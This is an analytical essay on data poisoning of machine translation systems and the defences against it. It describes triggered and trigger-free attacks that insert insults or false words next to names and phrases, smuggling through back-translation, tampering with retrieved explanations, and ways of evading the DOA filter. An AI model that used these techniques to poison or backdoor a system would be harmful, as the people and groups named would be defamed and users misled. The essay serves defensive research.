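The study's abstract says that DOA reduces the success of attacks by up to 89.0%. That figure comes from an attack with an inserted trigger, in which a nonsense token such as "cf" in the German made the system add a long toxin to the English. DOA found 99.7% of the poisoned pairs and cut the success rate from 89.0% to zero. Without an inserted trigger, the largest reduction was 69.1 points, for short additions in German. (The Czech results for inserted triggers look as if two rows had changed places. According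 to the study, DOA removed all the poison in one of these attacks, which nevertheless still succeeded 36.8% of the time.)

### Why the results vary so much

Attack success after filtering varied widely between phrases. For short additions in German, the average success rate was 20.0%, with a standard deviation of 37.3 points. DOA judges whole phrase pairs, so it tends to remove either nearly all of an attacker's sentences or hardly any, and in the second case it gives almost no protection. In the tests of inserted triggers, which used five nonsense tokens, DOA found exactly 60% of the poison with short toxins in both languages. This is what would happen if it caught all the poison for three tokens and none for the other two.

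Wang and colleagues attribute the spread in results for long additions in German to "the vaccine and immigrant cases", which DOA missed, and report attack success rates around zero for the rest. But the average was 41.3%, and two failures among eight phrases could raise it no higher than 25%. The figures fit better if the researchers mean all four of the immigration and health words. In that case, DOA worked on names and failed on ordinary nouns, perhaps because a clause like "which is useless" reads naturally after "the vaccine". The long toxins for names were clumsier, as in a poisoned sentence about a presenter filling in on "CNN the worst company Money".

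The researchers do not explain why DOA found only 2% of the poisoned pairs with long toxins in Czech. They mention that word alignment may work less well with little parallel text, between very different languages, or where words have many forms. Czech nouns have many endings, which could spread the poison across phrase pairs too rare for DOA to examine. But this would affect short toxins too, and DOA found about half of the pairs with those.

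DOA missed most replacements in both languages, finding only 11.5% of the poisoned pairs in German and 7.8% in Czech. GPT-2 scores only the English, so a false sentence passes if it is fluent. For example, if "stop refugees" replaces "help refugees", the English still reads well, and restoring the right word does not improve the score much. Some replacements in the test were not fluent, such as "Albert Elizabeth" for Albert Einstein, so an attacker who chose words more carefully would probably evade detection more often. The attack's success rate in German still fell by 17 points, more than expected from removing about a ninth of the poisoned pairs. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of this.

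DOA did better against smuggling. The researchers point out that attacks through back-translation need many more sentences, so removing some of them can be enough to stop the attack. A smuggled sentence also has the mismatch that DOA checks for.

The filter also discards a lot of clean text. In the German smuggling attack, it found 78% of the poisoned pairs, but only about a quarter of everything it discarded was poisoned. With 1,024 poisoned sentences, this means it removed roughly 800 poisoned pairs and 2,400 clean ones. General translation quality did not suffer, and BLEU changed by no more than 0.3 points in any experiment. But BLEU would not show whether the filter had removed the only correct translations of a rare name.

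### What a filter like this needs

DOA requires no knowledge of the target phrase, the toxin or the translation model, which makes it the most practical of the tested filters. But it can miss small attacks because it skips rare phrase pairs. Sixteen poisoned examples were enough to attack "help refugees", and because their German wording varies, they could form several different phrase pairs, each too rare for DOA to examine. The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition and suggest that developers can set them more cautiously, although examining more phrases takes longer. They did not test DOA against an attacker who knew about it and chose toxins to evade it.

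The method also depends on a good language model for the target language, which few low-resource languages have. If the attacker also poisoned that model, it might rate the toxic phrase as natural. Wang and colleagues call this "exceedingly unlikely", but developers often train language models and translators on the same web crawls, so a planted page could reach both. The alignment program seems less vulnerable, since it was trained on the poisoned corpus in these experiments and still helped to find the poison.

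Wallace and colleagues tested two ways of helping a person find poisoned examples. Both tests used film reviews, not translations, and only concealed poison, which never mentions the target phrase. In the first method, the defender reads the training examples in order of perplexity, starting with the highest. Perplexity is high for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The 622 highest-ranked examples, about 9% of the data, included 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, four times as many as reading the same number at random would find. A defender who stopped there would still miss nearly two thirds of the poisoned examples. Genuine reviews with unusual wording also ranked high.

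Checking 9% of a corpus of 29.6 million sentence pairs would mean reading more than 2.6 million pairs. The search would probably also find a smaller share of the poison, because the concealed examples were partly nonsense, while a poisoned pair copied from a good translation reads normally.

In the second search, the defender collects sentences that contain the target phrase and that the model mistranslates, then looks for training examples with similar internal representations. This found 42 of the 50 poisoned examples among the first 1,555 results, which made up 22% of the data. It works only after someone has noticed the attack and identified the phrase, so it is mainly useful for finding concealed poison that a text search for the phrase would miss.

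Xu and colleagues proposed a check for names that an attacker is likely to choose, but did not test it. Developers would use word lists to search for offensive or otherwise unusual words near those names, and exclude suspicious sentences. This search could find "fraud Albert Einstein" but would probably miss "honest immigrants". It would also flag genuine sentences, since newspapers report on fraud and illegal immigration. Checking whether the source sentence contains a matching word would avoid many of these false alarms.

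### Limiting what the model learns

If poison gets past the filters, correct examples of the same phrase can still counteract it. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest adding verified clean pairs for phrases that need protection. In their experiments on collisions, the attack on "immigrants" in the production-scale system almost always failed when clean pairs outnumbered poisoned ones by about 12 to 1. At that ratio, protecting a phrase against 32 poisoned pairs would take about 400 clean ones, though the number could be quite different for another phrase or system.

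Someone has to write or check all those pairs, which the researchers admit would be costly. A developer could do this for heads of government and large companies, but not for every person or small business an attacker might choose. Developers are also least likely to think to protect the obscure names that are easiest to attack.

Fine-tuning on clean data nearly eliminated the attack on "immigrants". This defence does not always require guessing the target phrase, but it may not help with phrases missing from the clean data. Xu and colleagues advise organisations to fine-tune someone else's model only if they fully trust the supplier or can include enough clean pairs for sensitive phrases. They are most concerned about phrases that occur only a few times in the fine-tuning data, because some false translations of "immigrants" returned when the word was that rare.

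Training for a shorter time can also weaken an attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained their film-review classifier, its accuracy on ordinary reviews rose quickly and then levelled off, while the attack strengthened more gradually. Stopping early could therefore limit the attack while losing only some accuracy. But a developer who is unaware of the attack can't measure it, which makes it hard to know when to stop. In translation, stopping early could also worsen the handling of genuine rare names if the model needs many passes over the data to learn them.

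In the study that introduced smuggling, Wang and colleagues tested a different defence against poisoned monolingual text. They up-sampled the parallel corpus, so that the system trained on each genuine sentence pair several times for every back-translated one. Enough up-sampling partly protected the small system, but BLEU fell by more than two points. They attribute most of that loss to a difference in subject matter, since their parallel text came from talks, while the back-translated text and the test sentences came from news. A developer with parallel news text might lose less.

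Up-sampling the parallel text by a factor of eight did not stop the smuggling attack on Einstein, which still succeeded 43% of the time on the large corpus. The injection attack no longer worked at all, but it had hardly worked without the defence either.

Smuggling probably kept working when the parallel text was up-sampled because that text contained only 109 of the 724 clean mentions of Einstein. If the system saw each of those eight times, the poison's share of all mentions would still be 41%, down from 59%. If a name never occurs in the parallel text, up-sampling adds no correct examples of it, however large the factor, though it may still reduce the general influence of the back-translated text.

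Researchers have also tried to remove backdoors from finished models. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) uses a small set of clean examples to work out which parts of a network to weaken. On one image dataset, this lowered the average success rate of 14 attacks by 95.6 percentage points and accuracy by only 1.8. The method assumes that the trigger is a change to an otherwise normal input, and trains the model to give the right answer despite that change. In targeted mistranslation, the input is already normal, so the clean examples would probably have to include the target phrase.

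### Checking inputs and translations

Some defences for text classifiers clean the input before the model processes it. Onion, for instance, uses a language model to find and delete words that don't fit their surroundings, such as a stray "cf". Among the earlier defences that Wang and colleagues review, only one, by Fan and colleagues (2021), had been tried on translation, and it also has to modify the input. Wang and colleagues object that removing or changing words in a source sentence can leave the translation incomplete or incoherent. Deleting a word does less harm in classification, because a model can usually still classify a review correctly without it.

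With a trigger-free attack, there may be nothing suspicious to remove. "Albert Einstein" fits well in a sentence about physics, so a fluency check is unlikely to flag the name. If it did, deleting the name might keep the attacker's insult out of the translation, but it would also remove the person the sentence is about.

A developer could instead change the input only for testing, by translating the same sentence with different names and comparing the results. The system that Xu and colleagues poisoned changed "help" to "stop" for refugees but not for immigrants. Such a comparison would reveal this only if the developer tested the right phrase.

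Another option is to compare each finished translation with its source. In critical-error detection, a second model decides whether a translation changes the meaning in a way that could have serious consequences. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested language models on this task with English-to-German translations. Its more detailed prompts list the errors to look for: added or missing abuse, changes that affect health or safety, wrong names, reversed or altered sentiment, and wrong numbers. Most of the toxins in the poisoning studies fit one of these categories, including "useless vaccine" and the death toll that changed from 62 to 62,300.

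The researchers scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A version of GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on about 171,500 labelled translations did best on both datasets, scoring 0.92 on the one from 2022 but only 0.51 on the one from 2021. Chopra and colleagues explain that the 2021 dataset contains subtler changes in meaning, which makes it the better guide to how well a detector would work against a careful attacker. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored between 0.33 and 0.42 on the 2021 dataset, depending on the prompt and on whether the researchers combined several answers. More recent models would probably do better.

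None of the translations came from a deliberately poisoned system. A poisoned phrase may also be much rarer than the errors in these datasets. Even the 2022 test set had about one bad translation in 18. Suppose the phrase occurs once in 100,000 sentences and the detector wrongly flags 1% of good translations. A million sentences would then produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten correct flags. Counting the flags by phrase would help, because a poisoned system tends to make the same error whenever the phrase occurs, while false alarms should be more scattered.

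The detailed prompts also include an instruction to accept a translation when in doubt, so a mild addition such as "honest immigrants" might pass. Still, unlike DOA, this kind of detector compares the translation with the source, so it could in principle flag "stop refugees" as wrong even though the English is fluent. Developers could also use it to filter sentence pairs before training, but they would have to run a language model on every pair.

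### Supplying the correct name

A translation system built on a language model can receive the correct translation of a name along with the sentence to be translated. Several teams tried this in SemEval-2025 Task 2, a competition on translating English sentences that contain names into ten languages. Many of the names have no literal equivalent. For example, the Korean title of the film *Night at the Museum* means "The Museum is Alive".

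Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, gave GPT-4o the names and descriptions of things named in the text from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. The competition's score combines general translation quality with the share of names translated correctly. Depending on the language, GPT-4o scored between 33 and 62 alone and between 85 and 94 with the Wikidata entries. Having the model also check and revise its own translations added another 0.2 to 1.7 points.

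The organisers had supplied the right Wikidata entry for each sentence, whereas a deployed system would have to find it. In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Abubakar, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash less precise help, consisting of names and example translations. This made little difference in nine of the ten languages, where the model's score changed by less than two points, but in French the score fell by more than three. The names came from the competition's training data, so they may often not have included the one in the test sentence.

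Their results also show that general quality scores poorly reflect errors in names. A smaller model they fine-tuned to translate into Japanese scored 89 out of 100 on COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, but got only 13% of the names right.

Neither team tested a poisoned system. Supplying the correct name should help most against replacements, such as "Tesla" for "Ford", if the model uses the name it is given. It would help less against additions such as "Dopey Albert Einstein", which contains the full correct name and so would pass a check that only looks for the name. A list of names also wouldn't cover "help refugees", although a provider could add ordinary phrases to the list.

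Retrieved information can also cause errors. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models correct and incorrect explanations of idioms before asking for a translation. For example, they falsely explained a Finnish idiom meaning "down the drain" as "to good use". A language model rated how well each translation conveyed the idiom's meaning, from 0 to 3. Qwen2.5-7B's translations averaged 1.2 without an explanation, 2.3 with a correct one and 0.8 with one that gave the opposite meaning.

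When given explanations with the opposite meaning, Qwen3-8B did worse with its reasoning mode on, averaging 0.4 compared with 0.8 with it off. Its written reasoning often included the contradiction between the explanation and the sentence, but the final translation still followed the explanation. Misleading explanations also made Qwen2.5-7B more confident in its translations of the idioms, so low confidence would not be a reliable warning.

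Sun and colleagues did not poison any training data, but the models they tested readily followed explanations. This suggests that if a provider uses retrieval to protect names, a correct entry might override a false translation learned in training. It also suggests that someone who could alter the entries might cause a mistranslation without poisoning the training data. This risk may be greatest for low-resource languages, where the models relied more on the explanations.

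Training a model to be more sceptical of retrieved information can make it perform worse when that information is correct. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples that combined false explanations with correct translations. For French idioms, this raised the model's score when given opposite meanings from 0.7 to 1.8, but lowered its score when given correct explanations from 2.5 to 2.2. For Hindi, the first score rose from 0.3 to 0.8 and the second fell from 2.1 to 1.7. A provider could avoid this trade-off by keeping its own verified list of names, but it would have to decide in advance which names to include.
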